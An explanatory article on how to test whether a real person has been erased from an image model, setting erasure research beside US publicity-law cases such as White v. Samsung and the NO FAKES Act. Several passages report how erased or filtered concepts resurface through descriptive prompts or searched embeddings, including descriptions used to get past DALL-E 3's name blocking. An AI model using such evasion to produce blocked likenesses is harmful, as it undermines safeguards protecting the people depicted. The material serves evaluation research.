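# Testing concept erasure in image models against legal standards of identifiability

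## What concept erasure is and what a test of it must establish

Concept erasure means changing a trained image model, or how someone runs it, so that the model stops producing a chosen concept. Researchers have erased objects, artists' styles, nudity and cartoon characters. The concept can also be a real person, called the target person, whose likeness a developer wants the model to stop drawing. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) traced the idea of a likeness through court cases going back to 1858. They concluded that a picture is someone's likeness if people looking at it can tell who it is, and that no single measurable trait determines this.

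One reason to erase a person from an image model is the right of publicity, the right in many US states to control commercial use of one's identity. A person can base a publicity claim on an image that copies neither their name nor their face. Prompting the model with the person's name and checking the faces it produces is therefore a weak test of erasure.

Suppose that Perrin Aldecott, a fictional person, has presented a television quiz called *The Ninth Bell* for twenty years. He always wears a mustard-yellow suit and white-framed glasses. The stage is blue and six-sided, he rings a brass handbell at the end of each round, and a scorekeeper in a red gown stands beside him. Suppose too that a developer has erased "Perrin Aldecott" from an image model.

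### From a prompt to a picture

Most erasure research concerns diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. Erasure methods for autoregressive models, which build an image one piece at a time, were still scarce when *EAR* (2025) proposed one. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) use Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models, to explain the usual design.

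Training starts from captioned pictures, mostly scraped from the web. An autoencoder compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. The training program adds random noise to the latent, and a neural network has to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the caption. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make this error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert n - \Phi_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

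Here *n* is the added noise, *z_t* is the noisy latent at step *t*, *c* is the caption in numerical form, and Φ is the network's prediction. A caption lowers the error whenever it carries information about the picture. If thousands of photographs of the same man are captioned "Perrin Aldecott", the name helps the network predict the image under the noise, and training stores the link between the name and his appearance in the parameters.

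To generate an image, the model runs the process backwards from pure noise. A text encoder, typically the text half of CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions), first turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with related uses. The network then predicts the noise in the latent, and the sampler removes some of it. This repeats for perhaps fifty steps. A decoder then turns the finished latent into a picture.

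The prompt enters the model through cross-attention layers. Each part of the developing image produces a query, and each word of the prompt produces a key and a value. When a query matches a word's key well, that part of the image takes in more of that word's value. Two matrices produce the keys and values from the prompt's embeddings. *TRACE* (2025) states that these matrices determine how textual concepts influence the image, and many erasure methods edit them.

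One more device strengthens the prompt's hold. Ho and Salimans introduced it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), and erasure papers still build on it. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, ∅. The sampler combines them:

$$\tilde{\Phi}(z_t, c) = \Phi(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\left[\Phi(z_t, c) - \Phi(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

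The bracket is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction, and the guidance scale α multiplies it. At α = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at α = 1 the result is the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the model also shifts away from the unguided prediction. At α = 3, the formula gives three times the prompted prediction minus twice the empty-prompt prediction. This matters for erasure because guidance multiplies any link between a phrase and Aldecott's face that remains after an edit, and it multiplies a faint link by the same factor as a strong one.

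### How a name comes to produce a face

A model trained on pictures of many people tends to draw average or indistinct faces. Bariach and colleagues explain that with enough pictures of one person, it can place that person in new settings and styles, because it has learned to associate the pixels with the label.

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many training images of a person three versions of Stable Diffusion needed to imitate that person. The researchers chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians who appear in the training data with widely varying frequency, generated 1,000 images of each, and used a face-recognition network to compare the results with real photographs. Similarity jumped at 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians in versions 1.1 and 1.5, and at 527 and 369 in version 2.1. These estimates come from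 existing models. The researchers did not run the direct experiment, which would be to retrain a model while gradually adding one person's photographs, and which would be very expensive.

The thresholds in that study had exceptions. The model drew one actor well even though only 172 images carried one spelling of her name. Another 12,177 images used a spelling that differed by one letter, and the text encoder gave the two spellings almost the same embedding (a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction). The model drew another celebrity poorly even though she had 706 images. She was alone in only six of them, and Verma and colleagues suspect that group photographs keep a model from linking the name to the right face.

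*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four more recent models on 1,269 names from Wikipedia, ranging from very famous to obscure, and on made-up names with similar spellings. When the models did not know a name, they invented a plausible face. Fame correlated moderately with how closely the generated face matched the real one (r between 0.36 and 0.53, depending on the model), and for the least famous tenth, the researchers' probe could hardly distinguish real names from made-up ones. Erasing a person the model never learned will therefore look like a perfect success, so a tester has to show first that the original model could draw Aldecott.

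### Other ways to the same face

Besides his name, the captions on Aldecott's photographs include the title of his show, the words "quiz host", mentions of the bell and the yellow suit, and the name of his scorekeeper. All of these help the network predict the same pixels. There is some evidence that different cues can activate the same representation inside a model. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) recounts that Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that respond to one concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a picture of the written name. *MagicNaming* (2024) looks at text embeddings. A celebrity's name gives a consistent face because of where its embedding lies, and the method finds similar points for people without famous names. Spelling out a name is probably not the only way to reach such a point.

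The clearest measurements come from fictional characters. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to produce 50 copyrighted characters with an open model. Prompts with the character's name produced about 60% of them, and 60-word descriptions without the name produced about 48%. Of the several ways they ranked single keywords, the best was by how often a word appeared in the same captions as the character's name in LAION, a huge public set of captioned web images. Twenty keywords chosen this way produced more of the characters than the full descriptions did, as one would expect if the model had learned from captions to link those words to the characters.

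Unlike characters, most people do not have fixed costumes. In *Position*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) wrote about 300 descriptions of celebrities without their names and checked the resulting faces with a recognition network. Stable Diffusion XL produced a matching face for 78% of politicians and 64% of actors. DALL-E 3, a commercial system with rules against depicting public figures, did so for 51% and 42%. The models are now old and nobody had erased anything from them, so the figures measure the problem before any erasure. They also don't cover images that identify a person by something other than the face, since the network compared only faces.

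A prompt can produce an image of a real person even when the user has no one in mind. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 ordinary product phrases like those used by online shops. Of 108 phrases, 43 reproduced recognisable parts of training images, and some phrases for T-shirts returned real people who had modelled the clothes. Where the face was deformed or outside the frame, tattoos, haircut and pose could still identify the person. The effect was weaker in newer models but did not disappear. The researchers also found that groups of related phrases lead to groups of images, so removing one phrase to erase a person leaves the related phrases in place.

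### What erasure changes, and what the alternatives change

Kim and Qi define the goal of erasure this way: when a prompt includes the unwanted concept, the model must not produce an image typical of that concept. Methods pursue this goal by training the model further, calculating new weights directly, or steering the model while it runs. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes their common principle as mapping the concept to something generic or empty. After such an edit, "Perrin Aldecott" might have the same effect as "a man".

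The definition refers to "a prompt that includes the concept", but it does not specify whether "the quiz host in the mustard suit with the brass bell" includes the concept of Aldecott. In practice, the developer supplies a name and the edit acts on that name. Methods differ in how far their effect spreads beyond that name.

Erasing a name sometimes also suppresses descriptions of the same subject. The method in *SHIFT* (2026), which steers newer models called flow transformers, suppressed the cartoon dog Snoopy under three aliases, including "the Peanuts dog", although the steering was computed from the name alone. An automatic score for how well the image matches "Snoopy" fell from 25.4 to 16.7 when the prompt used that alias, and from 28.0 to 14.4 when it used the name. But the trial used 80 prompts per alias with one random seed, and the score comes from CLIP, which Verma and colleagues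 consider unreliable for telling one human face from another, so showing a similar result for a person would need a different measurement.

A developer who wants to remove Aldecott has options besides concept erasure. Retraining the model from scratch without his photographs is the most thorough and by far the most expensive. A prompt filter, which blocks requests before they reach the model, is cheap, but one that looks for names can miss descriptions. He and colleagues used descriptions to generate characters whose names DALL-E 3 had blocked. An output filter checks the finished picture, so the wording of the prompt does not matter, but it has to be able to recognise Aldecott, which means the wider system still holds information about him even if the image model does not. Both filters also depend on the operator running them. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave them out, whereas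 an edit to the weights is part of the downloaded file.

### Removal and suppression

These measures serve two aims, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues people constantly confuse. Removal takes the influence of particular training data out of a model's parameters. Suppression stops the model, or the system around it, from outputting certain content. Retraining aims at removal. Filters and most methods called concept erasure, including those that alter the weights, suppress content.

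Suppressing a concept does not necessarily remove it, because the information may remain in the parameters and come out in response to some other input. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap by using seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasure with UCE, which directly rewrites the cross-attention weights, ordinary prompts produced the erased concept in 4.4% of images. When an algorithm searched for an embedding that would bring the concept back, the share rose to 71.2%. A more drastic method, which trains the model directly against the concept, stayed at 0.6% in both tests but damaged the rest of the model. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.2% of its images, compared with 75.0% for UCE. None of the thirteen concepts was a person, so the results show that a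 gap can exist but not how wide it would be for Aldecott.

Removal does not guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw something very like him, because the data included personal photographs that people had taken at places like Disney World and shared. Deciding which pictures to remove is just as hard when the concept is a person. The developer could delete only portraits of Aldecott, or also family photographs, crowd scenes where he stands at the back, and even pictures of fans dressed as him.

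Deletion also cannot stop a user from supplying the missing information. A model that has never seen Aldecott can draw a man in a mustard suit with a brass bell if the user describes one, and a viewer who knows the show may well think of him.

### What the test has to show

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the erasure, the developer generates 100 images with the prompt "Perrin Aldecott on stage", and viewers who know the show identify him in 94. After the erasure, they identify him in one of 100. By this test, the leakage rate, which is the share of images from the erased model in which people identify the target person, is 1%.

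Now the developer leaves out the name and describes the host, the suit, the stage and the bell. The erased model no longer produces Aldecott when prompted with his name, but viewers identify him in 38 of 100 images generated from this description. In 15 of these, a face-recognition network also finds his face. In the other 23, the man has a different face or has turned his back, and viewers recognize Aldecott from the rest of the image. This is evocation, which means bringing a specific person to mind without using the name or likeness.

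Finally, suppose that a comparable model trained without any pictures of Aldecott is given the same description, and that viewers identify him in 20 of its 100 images. Those 20 identifications don't depend on anything a model learned about him. The difference between 38 and 20 is evidence that the erasure was incomplete. But a publicity claim concerns the picture and how someone uses it, so all 38 images may count for that purpose. A tester needs both figures and has to state which question each is used to answer.

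A test must also guard against two ways of getting a misleadingly good score. A model that can no longer draw any quiz host will not leak Aldecott, but it has lost people and things that were never the target, which is called over-erasure. A tester who tries only a few mild prompts will also find little leakage. Recent benchmarks such as *EMMA* (2025) therefore include indirect descriptions, and attacks like the one Lu and colleagues used search for inputs that no person would think of typing. Even then, a low leakage rate holds only for the prompts, attacks and viewers used to measure it.

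## How courts and statutes decide that a person has been identified

The right of publicity is a matter of state law. Some states define it by statute, others leave it to common law, which judges develop case by case, and California has both. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), Judge Alfred Goodwin took the elements of California's common-law claim from an earlier case about the actor Clint Eastwood. A plaintiff can plead the claim by alleging that (1) the defendant used the plaintiff's identity, (2) the defendant appropriated the plaintiff's name or likeness to the defendant's advantage, commercial or otherwise, (3) the plaintiff did not consent, and (4) injury resulted.

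Consent, advantage and injury depend on what somebody does with a picture, so testing an image model cannot settle them. An erasure test instead uses the element of identity. Whether a picture uses the plaintiff's identity depends largely on whether people who see it take it to refer to the plaintiff, and a tester can find that out by showing them pictures. California's statute covers only a knowing use, but under the common law mistake and inadvertence are no defence, as Judge Arthur Alarcón noted in his partial dissent in *White*. A picture that brings the fictional Perrin Aldecott to mind by accident could therefore still count as a use of his identity under the common law.

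The second element, as worded, covers only a name or a likeness. If courts applied that wording literally, a picture of a stranger in Aldecott's mustard suit could never support a claim. Much of the case law is about how far beyond that wording a claim can extend.

In many of these cases, a trial judge granted summary judgment, which ends a case before trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side, and an appeals court then reversed. Such a reversal means only that a jury *could* find that the defendant had used the plaintiff's identity. The cases are a good guide to the kinds of clue that can identify someone, but they give little guidance on how many viewers must recognize the person, since none of the courts set a figure.

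### Names, catchphrases and voices

In *Abdul-Jabbar v. General Motors* (1996), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that people do not lose a birth name by ceasing to use it. During the 1993 college basketball tournament, General Motors had run a commercial that asked who held the record for most outstanding player awards and answered "Lew Alcindor" on screen. Kareem Abdul-Jabbar was born with that name but had changed it more than twenty years earlier and no longer used it commercially. The trial judge thought he had abandoned it. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and left it to a jury to decide whether the name still meant Abdul-Jabbar to viewers. Similarly, a developer who erases only a performer's current name from an image model may leave in place an older name that still identifies the performer.

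In *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983), the Sixth Circuit held that a company had appropriated Johnny Carson's identity by selling portable toilets as "Here's Johnny", the phrase that introduced the television host every night. The court was applying Michigan law to a case that a judge had tried without a jury. The majority added that a "John William Carson Portable Toilet" would have been lawful because, although it would have carried his actual name, it would not have traded on his identity as a celebrity. On this view, a name is neither necessary for identification nor always enough.

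In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford's advertising agency hired a singer to perform one of Bette Midler's songs and told her to sound as much like Midler as she could. Several people told Midler they thought she had made the commercial. Her claim under California's statute failed because the voice was someone else's and the Ninth Circuit read "likeness" to mean a visual image. Her common-law claim survived, and whether Ford had taken part of her identity became a question of fact. The result matters for images too, because the common law can cover an advertisement that the statute does not.

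### Figures without a visible face

A television advertisement for Winston cigarettes used a photograph of the professional racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher at the wheel of his car. Nobody could make out his features, and the advertisers had changed his number from 11 to 71 and added a spoiler with the brand's name on it. The trial judge granted the advertisers summary judgment because viewers could not recognise the driver. The appeals court reversed in *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1974) because the trial judge had overlooked the car's decorations, a thin white pinstripe and an oval around the number. Only Motschenbacher's cars had these decorations, and some viewers had recognised the car and inferred that he was driving it. A jury would have to decide whether the advertisers had appropriated his identity.

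This case is the closest of the older ones to concept erasure, because the advertisers altered the most explicit label in the picture but he was still identifiable from the smaller marks.

However, the marks can identify a person only if there is somebody in the picture. An Oklahoma appeals court later rejected, without a trial, a racing driver's claim that Lightning McQueen, the talking car in Pixar's film *Cars*, was his likeness. Both cars were red with a yellow 95 on the side, but McQueen has no driver whom a viewer could mistake for the plaintiff.

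Posture can also identify a person. In *Newcombe v. Adolf Coors Co* (9th Cir. 1998), Don Newcombe, a baseball pitcher who had retired more than thirty years earlier, sued over a drawing in a beer advertisement. The pitcher in the drawing had no distinct face and wore number 39 instead of Newcombe's 36. But he was posed in Newcombe's windup, and the artist had worked from an old newspaper photograph of Newcombe. The judges compared the drawing with the photograph and let the publicity claims go to a jury.

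In *Krouse v. Chrysler Canada* (1973), a Canadian professional footballer lost his claim even though people could tell who he was. He appeared in an action photograph on an advertising novelty that helped television viewers identify players by their numbers. The photograph showed him from behind, but his number identified him. The Ontario Court of Appeal accepted that the law protects people against the appropriation of their personality, but it reversed the trial judge's award of damages. The judges thought that Chrysler had used the game of football to sell cars and that readers would not suppose Krouse was endorsing them.

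### The robot beside the game board

The advertisement in *White*, for Samsung video recorders, showed a robot in a blond wig, a long gown and large jewellery, turning a letter on a board that looked like the set of the television game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The caption was "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Vanna White, the show's hostess, had neither agreed to the advertisement nor been paid for it. She sued under California's statute, the common law and federal trademark law, and the trial judge granted summary judgment against her on every claim.

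The appeals judges agreed with the trial judge that Samsung's robot was not White's likeness under the statute. It was plainly a machine, and nobody had shaped it to match her features, as they might a mannequin. Goodwin left open when a caricature or an impressionistic resemblance might become a likeness. Alarcón thought no reasonable jury could find that the robot was a likeness of White.

The common-law claim survived because Goodwin did not read the words "name or likeness" as a limit. The California court in the Eastwood case had held that a plaintiff *may* plead the claim that way, and it had no reason to consider other ways because the defendant had used Eastwood's name and photograph. The phrase came from a 1960 article by the legal scholar William Prosser, who was describing the cases that had come up so far and thought it possible to appropriate an identity by impersonation, without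 using a name or likeness. *Motschenbacher*, *Midler* and *Carson* then supplied examples. Goodwin drew from these the general rule that the means a defendant used matter only as evidence of whether the defendant took the plaintiff's identity. He wrote that a list of nine forbidden methods would merely challenge a clever advertiser to come up with a tenth.

Goodwin reasoned that the robot identified White through a combination of clues, each of which alone would fit many people. Plenty of women have blond hair and wear long gowns and large jewellery, and some of them may turn letters on a board, perhaps while playing Scrabble. But only one did so, dressed like that, on the set of *Wheel of Fortune*. As a second example, he described a bald, dark-skinned robot in a red basketball uniform with the number 23, dunking one-handed with its tongue out, and said that any sports viewer would think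 of Michael Jordan. He also noted that the defendants called their advertisement the "Vanna White" ad.

All this established only that White could take her claims to a jury. A jury later awarded her $403,000.

### Whether reminding people of someone is enough

Alarcón conceded that anyone who saw the advertisement would be reminded of White, but denied that this identified her. He argued that in *Motschenbacher*, *Midler* and *Carson*, the only information about who was involved came from characteristics unique to the plaintiff, which made it seem that the plaintiff had taken part. In White's case, he said, everyone could see a robot, the wig and gown were common among game-show hostesses, and the set belonged to the programme. He accused the majority of confusing White with the role she played. He also noted that California's legislature amended the statute in 1984, ten years after *Motschenbacher*,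 to add voice and signature but not identity.

The Ninth Circuit then refused to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Judge Alex Kozinski, joined by two colleagues, dissented from that refusal in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1993). He argued that the majority had overprotected celebrities by making it unlawful for advertisers "to remind the public of a celebrity", which he thought took far too much away from everyone else. Intellectual property rights, he argued, protect only against specific kinds of taking. Publishing copies of *Presumed Innocent* is illegal, but a novelist may write about another idealistic young prosecutor on trial for a crime he didn't commit, even if readers think of the first book. Copyright lets people reuse ideas and make parodies, but the new right had no such limits.

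Kozinski also argued that the set, rather than the robot, identified Vanna White in the advertisement. He said nobody would think of her if the game board were removed, but everyone still would if the board stayed and the robot were replaced by a brunette woman or a monkey in a wig and gown. In his view, the court had therefore given White an exclusive right in "what she does for a living".

He also worried that the rule doesn't specify how much of the public must recognize the person and doesn't require intent. If a character in a Florida commercial reminds people in Reno of their local news anchor, who lives in California, the advertiser could owe damages despite never having heard of the anchor.

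Goodwin's opinion came before Kozinski's, so it does not answer him directly, but it contains the opposing argument. The most famous people are the easiest to evoke without a name or a face, and advertisers want their identities most, so a right that covers only names and faces would fail to protect the people with the most to lose. Goodwin argues that the clues identify White in combination, so he already grants that no single clue, including the game board, identifies her.

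Kozinski seems to be right on the narrow point. If the board is both necessary and sufficient for identification, the wig and gown add little. Goodwin never considered the board with somebody else standing next to it. But this is a factual claim about what viewers think, and neither judge cited evidence from viewers. Such evidence is easy to get with an image model. A tester can generate Aldecott's six-sided blue stage with and without the brass bell, or with a woman in a grey coat where he usually stands, and ask people who know *The Ninth Bell* whom they think of.

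The dispute over roles arose again in *Wendt v. Host International* (1997). Host ran airport bars modelled on the television series *Cheers*, under a licence from the series' owner, and put two animatronic customers in them. The actors George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played two regulars at the bar, said that the robots resembled them. Host answered that the robots depicted characters it was licensed to use. The trial judge compared the robots and the actors side by side, saw no similarity except that one robot, like one of the actors, was heavier than the other, and granted summary judgment. The Ninth Circuit reversed on both the statutory and the common-law claims. The judges held that actors do not lose the right to control their own likeness by playing a fictional character, and that a jury should decide how closely the robots resembled the actors. Unlike White, the actors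 could pursue the claim that the robots were likenesses, because they said the robots had the actors' physical features.

Goodwin's rule therefore remained the law of the Ninth Circuit. It is the broadest standard a tester might adopt, and it is contested. California courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of California law, and Alarcón found no California decision that went as far.

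### Narrower tests

California's statute covers a photograph of a person only if that person is "readily identifiable", meaning that someone who looks at it with the naked eye can reasonably determine that it shows the person who is complaining. A match that only software can find doesn't meet this definition. The photograph must also depict the person, which is a stricter requirement than bringing them to mind. The statute doesn't define identifiability for a likeness, so the judges in *Newcombe* applied the definition for photographs and asked whether the pitcher in the drawing was readily identifiable as Newcombe.

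*Brophy v. Almanzar* concerned whether a tattoo could identify a man. The cover of a mixtape by the rapper Cardi B, whose real name is Belcalis Almanzar, showed her with a male model whose face was out of sight. A designer had copied Kevin Brophy's back tattoo from a photograph and edited it onto the model. In 2018 the federal trial court refused to end the case in Cardi B's favour. As Bariach and colleagues recount, it left the jury to decide whether the man on the cover was "sufficiently identifiable" as Brophy. In 2022 the jury found for Cardi B. A distinctive tattoo was enough to get Brophy a trial, and more clues of that sort might have strengthened his case.

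New York law is narrower. Sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law forbid the use of a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and New York courts recognise no wider common-law right that could support a claim like White's. In *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive* (2018), the actress Lindsay Lohan sued the makers of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. She said the game copied her look in a character and in two pieces of artwork showing a young blonde woman, who was taking a selfie in a bikini in one of them. New York's highest court held that a computer-generated figure can be a portrait. But it dismissed the case without sending it to a jury, because the artwork showed a generic, satirical version of a modern beach-going young woman and nobody could reasonably identify her as Lohan.

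*Lohan* and *White* differ partly in the law applied and partly in the clues. The clues in *Lohan* described a type, and thousands of women fitted all of them. A picture of a quiz host in a bright suit would also fit many people. If it included the white-framed glasses, the handbell, the six-sided stage and the scorekeeper in red, it would fit hardly anyone but Aldecott. Under Goodwin's rule, a jury could then find that the picture identifies him even if the man in it has somebody else's face. A New York court would still ask whether the figure was a portrait of Aldecott.

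Recent state laws on digital replicas, meaning highly realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or appearance, set still narrower tests. New York's 2020 law on deceased performers covered a digital performance "so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe" that the performer had given it. California's 2024 laws instead require the replica to be computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as the individual's voice or visual likeness. Under California's test, unlike New York's, a replica can therefore qualify even if observers know that a computer made it.

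### The NO FAKES Act

The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), uses California's formula too. As introduced on 20 May 2026, the bill would give every individual the right to decide who may use their voice or visual likeness in a digital replica, and heirs could hold that right after the individual's death. A replica must be newly created, computer-generated, "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". It must also either show the individual in a picture they did not actually appear in or change the fundamental character of a real appearance.

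The robot in *White* does not meet this definition because it was neither realistic nor a visual likeness. A cartoon with Aldecott's exact face does not meet it either, because it isn't realistic, though it might still be his likeness under state law. In the invented test of the erased model, viewers identified Aldecott in 38 of 100 images, and 15 of those had his face. Those 15 are probably digital replicas if they look like photographs, while images with another man's face probably are not. Images that show him from behind are harder to classify, because a court would have to decide whether a suit and a posture can make a figure readily identifiable as his *visual likeness*. *Motschenbacher* does not settle that question, because it protected identity, which is broader than visual likeness.

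The bill has a separate rule for people who make tools. It would make them liable for distributing a product or service in any of these cases:

- its primary design purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of one or more specifically identified individuals;
- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from that;
- they market it for that purpose, or someone acting in concert with them does so with their knowledge.

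The maker of a tool that is not on the list would not be liable for the replicas that users publish merely because it supplied the tool. The maker of a listed tool would generally be liable only if it knew what the product was or deliberately avoided finding out. A general image model should normally fall outside the list, whether or not its developer has erased Aldecott from it. An add-on file trained to draw only Aldecott, and shared without his permission, would probably be covered. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 draws a similar distinction based on a tool's primary purpose or function.

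If the bill passed, many arguments about identification would begin outside court, because online services would have to remove a replica after a valid notice. The first person to decide whether a picture is readily identifiable as Aldecott might well be an employee of a website. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), by the law firm Manatt, describes a new procedure that lets the person who posted the material contest its removal, for instance by stating under penalty of perjury that it "is not a digital replica". Someone who knowingly misrepresents this would owe at least $25,000.

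As of autumn 2026, the bill has not become law, so state law still governs. Manatt counts this as the bill's fourth appearance in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The committee reported it with a replacement text, and a U.S. Senate committee draft begins the definition of a digital replica with the same words as before. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor, as Raw Story reported in *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

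### Identification is not confusion

A plaintiff claiming false endorsement must show a likelihood of confusion, meaning that the public is likely to believe wrongly that the plaintiff endorses a product. Plaintiffs usually bring these claims under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Showing that people recognise the plaintiff in a picture is not enough, because they can do so without forming that false belief.

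White also brought this claim, which Goodwin analyzed separately using eight factors from trademark law, including how well known she was, how carefully people choose video recorders, whether anyone had actually been confused, and what the advertisers intended. He found the evidence on similarity mixed, because everything about the advertisement identified White but the figure was clearly a robot. Although White had no evidence of actual confusion, Goodwin let the claim go to a jury, mainly because other celebrities in the same series of advertisements had taken payment for their endorsement, so readers might suppose she had too. Alarcón replied that nobody could confuse the two and that White had to prove actual deception to win damages.

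*Carson* separates identification from confusion even more clearly. The Sixth Circuit upheld the finding that customers were unlikely to think Johnny Carson had anything to do with the "Here's Johnny" toilets, so he lost on confusion, but he won on publicity because everybody knew the phrase referred to him. In *Krouse*, the court required something closer to endorsement, so the player got nothing even though he was identifiable. The United Kingdom has no right of publicity, as Bariach and colleagues explain, so a celebrity there has to argue that the seller misrepresented something.

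Those researchers combine the two questions in their definition of a likeness, which is a visual depiction that sufficiently identifies a person and is also "likely to create uncertainty among viewers as to whether it represents" that person. The first requirement fits the cases well, but the second gives strange results. Suppose that the erased model produces a flawless portrait of Aldecott and that all 100 viewers name him at once. None of them is uncertain whom it represents, so on a literal reading the portrait is not a likeness.

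Perhaps the researchers mean uncertainty about whether the picture is a real photograph. That reading would include the flawless portrait, but it would exclude one labeled as computer-generated and most drawings. It also fits badly with their remark that a generated likeness, unlike the typical deepfake, can appear in any kind of image and need not pass as real.

The second half comes from their reading of the case law. They say the courts in *Midler*, *Abdul-Jabbar*, *Brophy* and a dispute over a bar called the Velvet Elvis all relied on a likelihood of confusion. The Velvet Elvis case was mainly about trademarks, where confusion is the usual test. Some listeners did take the singer in Ford's commercial for Midler, but the Ninth Circuit described the wrong as taking part of her identity. The phrase they quote from *Brophy*, "sufficiently identifiable", is about recognition. An Israeli Supreme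 Court judgment supports them better. It concerned a coffee commercial with an actor who resembled George Clooney, the face of the rival brand Nespresso. The court held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness, since the commercial set out to ridicule rather than imitate. An American court that followed *White* could accept every fact in that judgment and still find that the commercial identified Clooney.

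An erasure test can use the first half of the definition and leave out the second. It can measure identification by asking viewers "Who is this?" Questions such as "Is this a real photograph of him?" or "Is he endorsing this?" measure beliefs that the person depicted may need to prove viewers hold, but for a different legal claim. A model can do well on those questions even if everyone who sees its pictures still names him.

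## Turning the legal standards into pass criteria and choosing whom to test

Most papers on erasing people count an erasure as successful when face-recognition software no longer returns the person's name. The usual test comes from *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used 200 celebrities chosen because the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source face classifier, recognised more than 99% of their Stable Diffusion 1.4 portraits. *MACE* erased 100 of these people and kept the other 100 to check for damage. The erasure failed on an image if the detector's top match among its 2,300 names was the erased celebrity. The erased celebrity was the top match for 96.48% of images before the erasure and 4.31% afterwards. For the people who were kept, recognition fell from 93.88% to 84.56%.

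Later work has largely kept this test. *UnHype* (2026) uses the same detector and simple prompts such as "a photo of" followed by the name, and *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) also uses the detector's first choice. *SELECT* (2025) is slightly stricter because it also reports how often the name is among the detector's top three or top five choices. Other papers use CLIP instead. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) rates an erasure as better when CLIP gives a lower score for the match between the picture and the celebrity's name. *Z-Erase* (2026) also uses CLIP for celebrities. Its 30 human raters judged the removal of objects, styles and abstract ideas, but not of people.

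These measures are much narrower than the law. A face detector does not register suits, stages or handbells, so the robot in *White* and the racing car in *Motschenbacher* would both have counted as successful erasures. The detector also cannot return a name that is missing from its list. California's standard for photographs is identification with the naked eye, and software may recognize someone a viewer would not, or miss someone a viewer would recognize.

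Some newer methods deliberately keep the parts of a picture that could identify someone without the face. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model prompted for Barack Obama may also draw a business suit or an American flag, and counts it as a fault if the erasure damages these too. Its method trains on pairs of prompts that differ only in the person, so that "Perrin Aldecott ringing a brass bell" would give the same result as "a man ringing a brass bell".

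Localised erasure has a similar aim, since it changes only the region of the image where the target appears. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) defines complete erasure as leaving "no identifiable visual evidence of the target concept". Taken literally, that would cover Aldecott's bell and stage. But the paper's celebrity test measures recognition accuracy and gives higher scores to methods that leave the rest of the picture alone. That is a sensible goal for people who still want to generate images of quiz shows, but under Goodwin's rule in *White*, such a method could work exactly as designed and still produce a picture that identifies Aldecott.

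### The nearest existing tests

No published study appears to have scored concept erasure by a publicity-law standard. The closest is *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), which tests commercial safeguards. The researchers, most of them at Sony AI, gave fourteen image models 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and logos. Some prompts named the subject, and others described it in keywords or in 30 or 60 words. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then checked each output for any recognisable person, character or logo. It was not given the prompt and was instructed to count partial, stylised and altered depictions, which makes this test much closer to the law than a face match.

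Prompts without the name produced recognisable content in 27–28% of attempts on average, and celebrities appeared less often than any other category. However, the judging model was right on only 67.7% of a labelled set of images, while always answering "no" would have been right on 53.5%. The score also counts anything recognisable, so a sports logo on a stranger's shirt would count against a model asked for a celebrity. The study did not test erasure, and Hoag and colleagues say their results are not an assessment of legal risk.

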